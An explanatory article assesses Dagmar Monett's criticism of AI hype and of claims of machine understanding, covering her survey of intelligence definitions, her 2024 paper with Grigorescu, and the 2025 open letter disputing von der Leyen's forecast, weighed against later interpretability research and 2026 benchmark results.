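# Dagmar Monett's public criticism of AI industry hype and of claims about large language models

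## Who Dagmar Monett is and where her criticism comes from

Dagmar Monett is a professor of computer science at the Berlin School of Economics and Law (HWR Berlin). In papers, lectures, letters and social media posts, she argues that AI companies oversell their products, that words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" do not fit the programs behind today's chatbots, and that the press and governments repeat the companies' claims without checking them. She has worked in AI since the 1990s, and her criticism grew out of research she began well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 on what people mean when they call something intelligent.

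Monett studied computer science in Havana, where she earned a diploma in mathematical cybernetics and later a master's degree specialising in AI. She also worked at the city's Centre for Biomaterials for most of the 1990s and ran its computing department from 1996 to 1999. She earned her doctorate in AI at Berlin's Humboldt University in 2005 and has held her professorship since August 2010, according to her staff page, HWR Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Dagmar Monett Díaz*. She teaches AI and software engineering in a department whose students split their time between the university and an employer. She has more than 30 years of research and teaching experience, according to a conference biography, Agile Testing Days' *Dagmar Monett*.

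Her technical interests include optimisation, the search for the best solution to a precisely stated problem. So when she later attacked treating whole societies as things to optimise, she was writing about methods from her own field.

Her doubts appear in her talks as early as November 2018, when she gave a keynote in Frankfurt titled "Can AI be freed from the misinterpretations heaped upon it?" In June 2021 she gave another, "The I in AI (or why there is still none)". She and her colleagues also studied how listed companies use AI vocabulary in their annual reports, and published the study in 2022. A research project on the "promises, fallacies, and pitfalls" of AI followed that winter.

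### Language models, AGI and hype

Much of her recent criticism concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the right token would have scored slightly higher. It repeats this process across much of what people have put online.

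To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many developers also connect it to search engines and other software.

None of this settles whether such a program understands anything. Sceptics point out that such programs are first trained to predict text. Their opponents answer that predicting text well may require something like knowledge of the world, and that later training rewards correct answers as well as likely ones.

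Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI able to do most or all intellectual work that people can do. The term became current in the early 2000s, according to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association. Researchers wanted a name for that ambition, to keep it apart from programs that do one thing well, such as translating or playing a game. The ambition itself is much older. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, a forecast retold in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

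People disagree about where that finish line lies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected definitions that measure different things. One is a scale of skill that runs from "Emerging", for systems that match unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", for systems that outperform every skilled person. Others set an economic threshold, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. A firm could earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call a general intelligence, and a very capable system could fail to raise world output for years because regulators or customers hesitated. *A Definition of AGI*, written by researchers from some thirty institutions, responds to the lack of a concrete definition by proposing that an AGI must match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mind.

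In this debate, AI hype means claims about what AI systems can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Savannah Thais, then at Columbia University, gives a stricter definition in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), counting as hype any "performance claims, capability narratives, or system descriptions" that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For Thais, empirical support means reproducible research that is worded exactly and whose results hold outside the original experiment. A developer whose model scores well on a multiple-choice test can report the score, but it would be hype to report that the model understands language.

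By this definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made, so a forecast that comes true can still have been hype. The standard also applies to sceptics, whose evidence can be out of date. Thais's main example of hype is the self-driving car, which executives called nearly solved in 2015 and 2017. The example is fair for those years, but Thais also wrote in 2024 that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix.

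### The survey of definitions

The research behind Monett's criticism began at the AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI), a small group she co-founded that was active from 2017 to 2020. AGISI aimed to understand intelligence "in order to build beneficial AI" and to develop tools for monitoring its social and economic consequences. It also sent written evidence to the British parliamentary committee then looking into AI.

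Her main collaborator there was Colin Lewis, who holds a doctorate in behavioural economics and data science. In *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis invited people to comment on definitions of intelligence and offer their own. An earlier survey had found people who teach AI starkly divided over what the term meant. Lewis blamed public confusion about the field partly on this lack of a shared definition, and hoped that a clearer message would help dispel myths among journalists, policymakers and investors. Monett and Lewis (2018) reported the first results in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* and expressed the same hope.

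The survey drew 567 participants from more than 57 countries and more than 15 fields, and the researchers examined over 343 definitions (Monett, Lampe and colleagues, 2020, *Intelligence Catalog-guided Tracking of the Evolution of (machine) Intelligence*). According to slides Monett showed in 2022, about four in five participants worked in academia, and the participants gave 4,128 opinions on the definitions they were shown. The survey treated human and machine intelligence separately. Two well-known symposia on the same question, in 1921 and 1986, had 14 and 25 contributors, all of them psychologists from the United States and Europe.

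The most accepted definition, which the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote for human intelligence, describes it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

Lewis asked recipients to pass the survey invitation on to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested, so the participants chose themselves, and nobody can say how well they represent AI researchers in general. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what share of the field holds a given view, but it is much better as a record of how many views there are.

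Monett, Hoge and Lewis (2019), in *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding*, argue that informed people fail to agree on what intelligence is partly because of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. Monett's slides present this as one of the survey's findings and illustrate it with a definition from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which intelligence is "concerned mainly with rational action" and an ideal agent takes the best action open to it. One slide shows that definition three times, word for word, presumably to illustrate that readers focus on different parts of the same sentence and then object to different things.

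If that is right, some of the disagreement over intelligence comes from the readers and would persist under any wording. A good definition could still be possible, and at the time Monett and Lewis thought the field could define its terms better. In 2020 they published a two-part paper that first set out quality criteria for definitions of intelligence and then tried to construct a definition. They also edited, with the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson, a hundred-page special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in which other researchers commented on one proposed definition of AI.

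In a related project, Monett and colleagues studied how that vocabulary had changed. They listed words from the survey's definitions and comments, then counted how often each occurred in the scientific literature, including the full text of 9,879 papers published between 1997 and 2020 at IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences. "Reason", "think", "perceive" and "communicate" had become rarer, while "learn", "adapt" and "predict" had become more common. In a set of papers going back more than 60 years, "learn" was rarest during the two AI winters, the periods of disappointment in the 1970s and around 1990 when funders cut their support.

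The team counted words without analysing what researchers meant by them, and named that analysis as its next task. Still, researchers used the grander verbs less as their systems improved. The data end in 2020, before companies began to sell "reasoning models". In the same paper, the team complained of "exacerbated media AI hype", which it believed divided researchers and drew investment towards quick gains.

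### From definitions to criticism

Monett's public criticism follows closely from this research. If people do not agree on what "intelligence" means, an announcement that a machine has it is hard to test.

Her 2022 slides set out several definitions of intelligence, including one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure it by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, sees the essence of intelligence as adapting to the environment with too little knowledge and too few resources, and says an intelligent system should learn from experience. A language model that writes working software and passes professional exams, but whose parameters stay fixed after training, does rather well by Legg and Hutter's measure because it reaches many kinds of goal. It is a doubtful case under Wang's definition, because the model itself keeps nothing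 from a conversation unless someone attaches a memory to it. A company and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the model is intelligent while agreeing about everything it does.

This argument is much stronger against announcements that depend on the word "intelligence" than against those that name a task. Anyone can check whether a model can solve a given set of mathematics problems, whatever they think intelligence is.

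Some scholars also reject the demand for a definition. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises one argument that AGI may already exist. According to this argument, people recognise general intelligence in one another from accumulated evidence, without an exact definition or a single decisive test. On this view, current models perform in ways comparable to human experts, which is more evidence than people require to consider a stranger intelligent.

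This is a serious reply, and it moves the dispute from words to evidence, which is more likely to settle it. But it holds only if behaviour is as good a sign of intelligence in a program built from human writing as it is in a person. Fluent text has misled people before. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. Today's models do far more, so the comparison does not disprove that they are intelligent, but it explains why a critic would want evidence beyond a convincing conversation.

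*Defining Intelligence*, a later paper that cites the work of Monett and Lewis, takes a position in between. It concludes that the evidence so far supports speaking of artificial "achievement and expertise" more than of artificial intelligence. That wording gives full credit to a machine's results without settling whether the machine is intelligent.

Monett herself has since moved from repairing the vocabulary to challenging the people who use it. The main public statements are these:

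- **October 2022:** a keynote on AI and education at a Council of Europe conference in Strasbourg.
- **2024:** a paper with Bogdan Grigorescu against the idea of machine intelligence.
- **2025:** a lecture in Tartu, Estonia, and in November a letter to the President of the European Commission.

She has also lectured in Copenhagen, posted on Twitter (now X) as @dmonett, and shared slides on SlideShare. Since 2023, X has limited what people can see without an account, so her posts are harder to access than her papers and slides.

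## The 2024 paper against the idea of machine intelligence

Monett argued against the idea of machine intelligence in *Deconstructing the AI Myth* (2024), a seven-page conference paper she wrote with Bogdan Grigorescu, who worked in technical architecture at eBay in London. They argue that companies have given ordinary software a misleading name, and that the name helps them gain control over how people work, learn and behave. The paper appeared in the proceedings of an e-learning conference, so many of its examples come from universities.

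They first argue that AI "is software; no magic is behind it" and that businesses have stretched the term to cover whatever they want to sell, fund or get into the news, including some products that contain no AI. They accept that a broad definition can be useful, and that the one in the EU's AI Act may be good enough for regulators. The Act defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

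To explain why people believe the hype, they use a 1986 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, which describes computer systems at five levels, from the circuits up to the languages in which programmers represent a problem. They suggest that most people who hype AI may not understand at least one of those levels. This may explain some credulous journalism, but it is a poor explanation for the forecasts of people who build AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, knew how software works, and he predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

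Describing AI as software does not settle whether it is intelligent, any more than describing a brain as a collection of cells settles whether people are.

Monett and Grigorescu then list ten causes of the boom, and hold that advances in computer science have contributed least. Chips and sensors come first, followed by data, which companies often take without consent. They say most of the algorithms date from the 1950s to the 1980s and that developers have since revamped them. The list also includes the large numbers of badly paid people who label data and screen out harmful material. The remaining causes are investment, courses, self-declared instructors, conferences and papers, shared programming tools, and marketing and media.

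### Algorithmification and the optimisation fallacy

They argue that all this contributes to what they call the optimisation fallacy, the belief that the best way to understand and handle complex processes and societies is to simplify them, break them into pieces and optimise them.

To optimise anything, a programmer has to define what counts as better with a formula a computer can calculate. A university that wants good teaching might choose the pass rate. The program then searches for whatever raises the pass rate and takes no account of anything the formula omits, such as whether the students learned much. Monett and Grigorescu object that such formulas are too narrow for social life and "cannot cope with novelty". They also object that companies use records of what people clicked or bought to predict, and then steer, what they will do next. They call the result algorithmification, the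 handing over of human decisions and behaviour to algorithms. Martin Hilbert, whom they quote, had already used the word in the title of a 2022 book chapter.

The fallacy is to treat a whole society as if it could be optimised like a train timetable, which few people would object to optimising. Monett and Grigorescu quote nobody who holds such a general belief. They do cite work on what companies do, including Shoshana Zuboff's on firms that profit from predicting behaviour, and a study of commercial programs that classified faces by gender more accurately for some groups than for others. This work is good support for the narrower claim that firms optimise what makes them money and other people are harmed by the errors.

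This part of the paper does not depend on whether machines are intelligent. Monett and Grigorescu attribute the problem more to optimisation and the people who control it than to AI itself. A model that understood every word could still rely on underpaid workers and data taken without consent.

### The case against machine intelligence

They separately argue against the concept of machine intelligence, calling it "fundamentally wishful" and saying it leads people to misjudge what the technology can do. They count talk of machines "understanding", "reasoning", "thinking" or "having emotions" among "unscientific claims becoming the norm".

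Monett and Grigorescu rely heavily on other authors for their case against machine intelligence. In a footnote, they state that the algorithms are not intelligent and refer readers to three works for the reasons, including Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* and a 1976 article by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. For the much stronger claim that there will probably never be an intelligent machine, they cite Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that it can be demonstrated from mathematics, computation, evolution and neurobiology. Monett and Grigorescu report this conclusion without the steps that lead to it, so their paper gives readers no independent reason to accept it. Their own arguments cover the AI boom, the optimisation fallacy and proposals for teaching people about AI.

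### The lecture in Tartu

On 6 May 2025, Monett presented the paper in a public lecture at the University of Tartu in Estonia, called *The Algorithmification of Society: A wake-up call*. An early slide links to a Bloomberg article about students falsely accused of cheating because of AI detectors, and to a report on nurses who warned that AI was putting patients at risk.

Much of what followed came almost word for word from the paper, a few lines to a slide. The low ranking of computer science has its own slide, in large type. On cheap labour she went a little further than the paper, writing of "millions of miserably-paid people" who make algorithms "appear 'intelligent'". Two summary slides, jokingly headed "Few Time; Read Paper", reduce the argument to phrases such as "AI *is* software" and "Machine intelligence is fundamentally wishful". Her closing advice was to question who makes a technology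 and for whom, and not to "rush or surrender" to algorithmification. The University of Tartu has also used the paper for an essay task on digital literacy in English studies.

Between the text slides, Monett showed pictures from Better Images of AI, a library of free illustrations, with quoted descriptions that she did not write. The bluntest sentence about understanding in the slide deck, "Yet these systems have no real understanding", comes from the description of a picture by Teresa Berndtsson. Monett chose to show it, and it agrees with the paper, but her own slides do not repeat the paper's list of suspect verbs. The same description also refers to a field "enabling computers to understand language", so it still applies the verb "understand" to machines.

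### McDermott's warning

McDermott had criticized other AI researchers for this same habit in 1976. A program runs the same whether its main loop is called UNDERSTAND or G0034, but people who read the name UNDERSTAND are likely to credit the program with understanding. McDermott thought the programmer was the most likely to be fooled. He advised programmers to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

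He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell extends the point to tests. Researchers named one set of questions a "reading comprehension" dataset, programs outscored people on it, and journalists wrote headlines saying that computers read better than humans. But a program can sometimes pass such a test by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, without having the skill the test is named after.

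LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe how a term can have a narrow technical meaning for specialists and a human one for everybody else. They call exploiting that gap "glosslighting". In one case, researchers who had language models write out intermediate steps before answering left it open whether the models were "actually 'reasoning'", yet they put "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" in their paper's title. A company can advertise reasoning in the everyday sense and, when challenged, fall back on the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues add that the word has its effect even if nobody intends to deceive.

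This strongly supports Monett's complaint about language but gives weaker support to her conclusion. McDermott held that a programmer who uses such a name is begging the question "until proven innocent", which allows that the name could later be justified. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that deep-learning systems did not understand their data in the human sense, but that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data could change that. Monett and Grigorescu cite both authors but reach a firmer conclusion than either.

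### What researchers have found inside the models

McDermott's test is unusually easy to apply to language models, because nobody names their working parts. Training sets billions of numbers, and researchers then have to find out what those numbers do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use research of this kind to build the strongest case against Monett's view. They take understanding to mean grasping how things connect, and look for mechanisms in the models that do this.

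One of their examples comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model made by Anthropic. Researchers trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. One pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge was named, described, mentioned in another language or shown in a photograph. Other bridges and landmarks could activate the pattern, but only weakly. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced the reply "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" to a question about its physical form.

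That last step matters most because a pattern that merely accompanies a topic could be a by-product, and a researcher who labels it "Golden Gate Bridge" could be repeating McDermott's mistake. Here the label led to a correct prediction about what would happen if somebody interfered with the pattern. Researchers still argue about how reliably the method finds the patterns a model uses.

A second example is Othello, a board game in which each move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. They had left all games with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data, and the model could produce legal moves in those games too.

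To see how, they trained small programs called probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Simple probes failed when trained to detect black and white discs. A later team trained them to detect "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and they recovered the whole board almost perfectly. Both teams also altered the model's internal record of the board. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, which showed that it was using something like a board, though nobody had given it one.

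This counts against the idea that a program trained to predict text can only repeat common sequences of words. It also counts against the charge that mathematical formulations "cannot cope with novelty", at least for new positions in a game with fixed rules. The world outside Othello is far larger and has no fixed rules, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against reading too much into the result. Near the end of a game, the model also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a single model can contain both kinds of mechanism, and that the useful question is which one handles a given task.

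Later research has not overturned that view. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review evidence that models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning, but they still treat the distinction between real and apparent understanding as open to debate.

### Where the models fail

A mixture of real structure and shortcuts should produce uneven results, and it does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

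The Google team began with elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. It kept a question only if it was simple and familiar, failing it would look absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The team then made each question part of a family of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a question family, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest of these scores, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Every model could solve nearly every family at least some of the time, so they mostly lacked consistency.

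The team looked for questions that models fail, so these figures do not give the error rate on everyday questions. Most people can do these tasks, but people can still get them wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did on text. Errors such as miscounting steaming mugs are evidence about a model's visual perception, and only indirectly about whether it understands language.

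Models do have a weakness in vision, though. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, models got between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions right. Eight models, each given three attempts, all failed on 461 of the 2,876 questions. Mitchell had already observed in 2021 that what people do without thinking, such as making sense of what they see, is often harder for machines than advanced mathematics.

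### Facts and words

As with "intelligence", people can agree on all these results and still disagree about the word. Experiments can settle the remaining factual question of how often models use the better mechanisms, and on which tasks.

They cannot settle what "understanding" should mean. If it means grasping connections, as Beckmann and Queloz propose, some models understand some things, though unevenly. Other philosophers tie meaning to acting in the world with a body, taking part in social life and seeking the truth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models form structured internal representations, but says these do not settle whether a model understands "in the human sense". On that view, no discovery about a model's circuits could show that it understands, because understanding also requires something outside the model.

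So "unscientific" is too broad. Researchers are doing science when they state what they mean by understanding and then intervene on a model to test for it. Monett's objection does hold for an advertisement that promises a chatbot that "understands you", because it offers no such test.

### How much computer science contributed

The low ranking of computer science is among the paper's more surprising claims, and Monett and Grigorescu offer no measurement to support it. A fair test would compare an older design and a newer one trained on the same data with the same computing power, but they cite no such test.

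They are right that the basic ideas are old. Mitchell agrees that deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s and took off around 2010 thanks to huge web datasets and fast parallel chips. But she also names a third cause, "innovations in training methods".

Language models also depend on a more recent invention, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its attention mechanism lets a model draw on relevant earlier words as it processes each new one. Keller and Eisenmann stress that this mechanism makes training on massive datasets possible. Without it, developers would have got much less out of the same chips and data. Because the causes multiply one another's effects, any ranking of them is doubtful, and it is hard to see how computer science could rank below courses and self-declared instructors.

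A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Companies like to present progress as a series of scientific breakthroughs and leave out the money, the electricity and the people who label the data.

### The warning of an AI winter

Monett and Grigorescu also wrote in 2024 that the field was "slowly imploding" and that the next AI winter "might be around the corner". They added that most branches of AI other than machine learning were already in their own winter, because investors and the press ignored them.

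Two years later, the field as a whole has had no such winter. That does not refute the warning, which gave neither a date nor a size for the cuts, but a forecast that vague can hardly turn out wrong. McDermott gave a similar warning in 1984, when he imagined funding collapsing within five years as self-driving vehicles failed to appear, and a winter did set in about five years later. The 2024 paper offered lost trust, lawsuits and a politicised debate as evidence, but no figures on investment.

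Earlier AI winters also had a cause that is absent now, which was stalled progress. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists had written down. According to Mitchell, these failed in situations the rules did not cover, progress stalled, and funding fell. In November 2026, by contrast, Kelly and colleagues opened their study of elementary failures with a list of recent successes, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

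Investors can lose confidence in a technology that works. Internet shares crashed in 2000 and funding for internet companies became scarce, but the number of people online kept growing. A fall in AI shares would likewise be evidence about expected profits, but weak evidence about whether the models understand anything.

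## The 2025 letter on AI nearing human reasoning

Monett next disputed a forecast by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, who said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Six months later, dozens of academics signed an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement.

### The speech and its sources

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that the EU's next long-term budget should leave more room for surprises, and used AI and natural disasters as examples. The EU had negotiated its current budget in 2019 and 2020 and had assigned 90% of it in advance. During those negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

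She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That point alone was enough to support her case for flexibility. If expectations about AI can shift by decades within one budget period, a government has good reason to keep some money uncommitted, whichever forecast is right.

Von der Leyen had worded this more carefully three months earlier at a summit in Paris. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). In May, she said "we" expected it.

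The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out what the May statement was based on. The Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotes, as Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. They came from the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI sell language models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

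In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Von der Leyen gave the early date in the budget speech but left out this uncertainty.

The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had included at least one link generated by ChatGPT in its reply to a request for documents. The ICCL's main objection was that the Commission had not disclosed its use of the chatbot. A spokesperson replied that staff had guidelines and that "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

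### The letter and the reply

The ICCL published the open letter on 10 November 2025. It had 73 signatories from Europe, including the UK, and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later there were more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. They write of the letter's warnings as their own.

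The evidence that Monett signed the letter is second-hand and comes from the forum Hacker News. Some readers there dismissed the letter because its signatories included professors of history and English. A user called Lapra replied with a list of signatories from computing and cognitive science, including "Prof. Dr. Dagmar Monett". Her inclusion in the list is not evidence that she helped to write the letter.

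The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's opening. The signatories called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They described the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", and warned that repeating them damaged Europe's credibility during a speculative bubble. They asked her to retract the statement, examine such claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence.

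A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning had to stay flexible.

This reply is fair to the speech's argument but less fair to its wording. Von der Leyen said "approach", and a machine can approach a human level without reaching it. But she also gave a year, and some people took this as a prediction. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect advanced AI soon, was titled *President of European Commission expects human level AI*. One reader there thought she was moving towards shorter timelines in general, based on what experts say, without trying to make a prediction herself.

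The word "experts" is a problem for that reading, because the Commission had cited three executives. Its spokesperson defended the planning but not the sources.

### The complaint about sources

The signatories objected that the Commission took its evidence from people who stood to gain from the forecast, and they also objected to the forecast itself. Either objection could be right without the other.

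The Commission's disclosure supports most of the complaint about sources. Asking only a product's maker whether it works deserves criticism even if the product does work. Other evidence was available, including the first *International AI Safety Report*, which around a hundred experts had published in January 2025. It reported that specialists' views on the pace of progress ranged from slow to extremely rapid.

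Judging what a language model can do takes some technical knowledge, but a historian is well placed to notice that a government has relied on a source with a stake in the matter. The people who dismissed the letter because of its signatories' academic fields missed this.

Such claims matter more if they shape policy, as Shrishak and Birhane argue they do. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the Commission's "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines are now more intelligent than people. Shrishak and Birhane note that he gave no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

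They then list the money and resources this takes. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on GPT@EC, its own generative AI project. The project relies on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft that cost the Commission nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

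Some of these examples have little to do with the forecast. The sum for GPT@EC is small for an institution of the Commission's size, and much of the cloud spending came before ChatGPT existed. Irish data centres also store photographs and run ordinary websites. The plan to triple capacity is a better example, because it commits land and electricity for years based on an assumption about demand. But a government could want more data centres just to run today's software on its own territory.

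### The complaint about the forecast

The signatories' objection to the forecast is harder to judge. They complained that the executives' claims did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof". It is fair to ask for empirical evidence for a forecast, but not formal proof, since nobody can prove when a technology will arrive.

Some data did support predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. In March 2025, METR published measurements showing that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months. So the signatories went too far if they meant that no such data existed, which is how CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* summarises their view. But METR had mostly measured software work, so anyone using its data to forecast "human reasoning" in 2026 had to assume that progress on such tasks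 would carry over to reasoning in general. Von der Leyen neither stated nor defended that assumption.

In her 2022 slides, Monett had already used an argument against the idea that AI is nearing human reasoning. She quoted Erik Larson, whose book she and Grigorescu later cited. Larson holds that success on narrow tasks brings general intelligence no closer. He argues that faster computers and more data have let engineers solve the easier problems, but that nobody knows how to get from those solutions to common sense.

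Larson's reason is that people use a kind of inference that, he argues, nobody knows how to program. Machine learning uses induction, which means generalising from many examples. People also use what philosophers call abduction, which means guessing at an explanation for a single odd fact. Somebody who sees a wet street and dry roofs may conclude that a cleaning lorry has passed, without having studied thousands of wet streets.

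If Larson is right, rising test scores could not support von der Leyen's forecast, however steeply they rose. This gives critics a reason to doubt the forecast regardless of who made it. But the argument would be much weaker if models that improve at familiar tasks also became much better at unfamiliar ones.

### What happened in 2026

Von der Leyen did not define "human reasoning", and the verdict on her forecast depends heavily on what she meant.

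If she meant the ability to solve hard reasoning problems, the forecast came true. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In November the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI.

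Mathematicians had stated these problems exactly, and a computer can check a proof. The ARC-AGI-3 test is closer to Larson's concern. It puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that when the test appeared, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%.

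Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

"Approach" is, if anything, too weak a word for this. On this reading, the signatories were wrong to call the statement inaccurate, and their complaint that it was unscientific means only that von der Leyen had not shown her evidence. Their complaint about sources still holds, because the statement could be correct even if the Commission had no sound basis for it.

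The evidence is more mixed if human reasoning means being able to do the work people are paid to do. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026). Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

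The 2.5% figure was only days old when the signatories published their letter, and it was good evidence for their side, because a model that fails 39 projects out of 40 is not close to a human professional. The figure then rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, to 41.3%. Calling that "approaching" is reasonable, though a client would replace a freelancer whose work was unacceptable on nearly six projects in ten.

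On this reading, the charge of inaccuracy was well founded in 2025 but has since become doubtful. The signatories could still fairly object that no one could have predicted the rise from the Commission's evidence. The complaint about sources holds on this reading too.

These results also count against the strong form of Larson's argument, that success on narrow tasks brings general ability no closer. The same model scored 79% on unfamiliar puzzles and completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, and its makers did not build it for either. If the strong form were true, progress across such different work in one year would be a strange coincidence. Larson could reply that a freelance project comes with a brief, whereas an employee often has to notice what needs doing. That reply supports a more modest argument, that high scores on set tasks do not show how far AI still is from general ability.

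The forecast fails if von der Leyen meant that AI would come close to matching people in every mainly non-physical occupation. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in all of these occupations. Assuming that it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

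The experts' date is the one von der Leyen said Europe had abandoned. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because the panel forecast when AI would meet a very high standard, while she spoke only of AI approaching human reasoning. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's results, and some members might now give earlier dates. But a model that fails most freelance projects is far from beating the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and editors at their jobs.

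Both complaints still hold on this reading. But the Commission's spokesperson rejected that reading, which leaves von der Leyen with a weaker claim that was easier to defend and much less striking.

### Interested people who may be right

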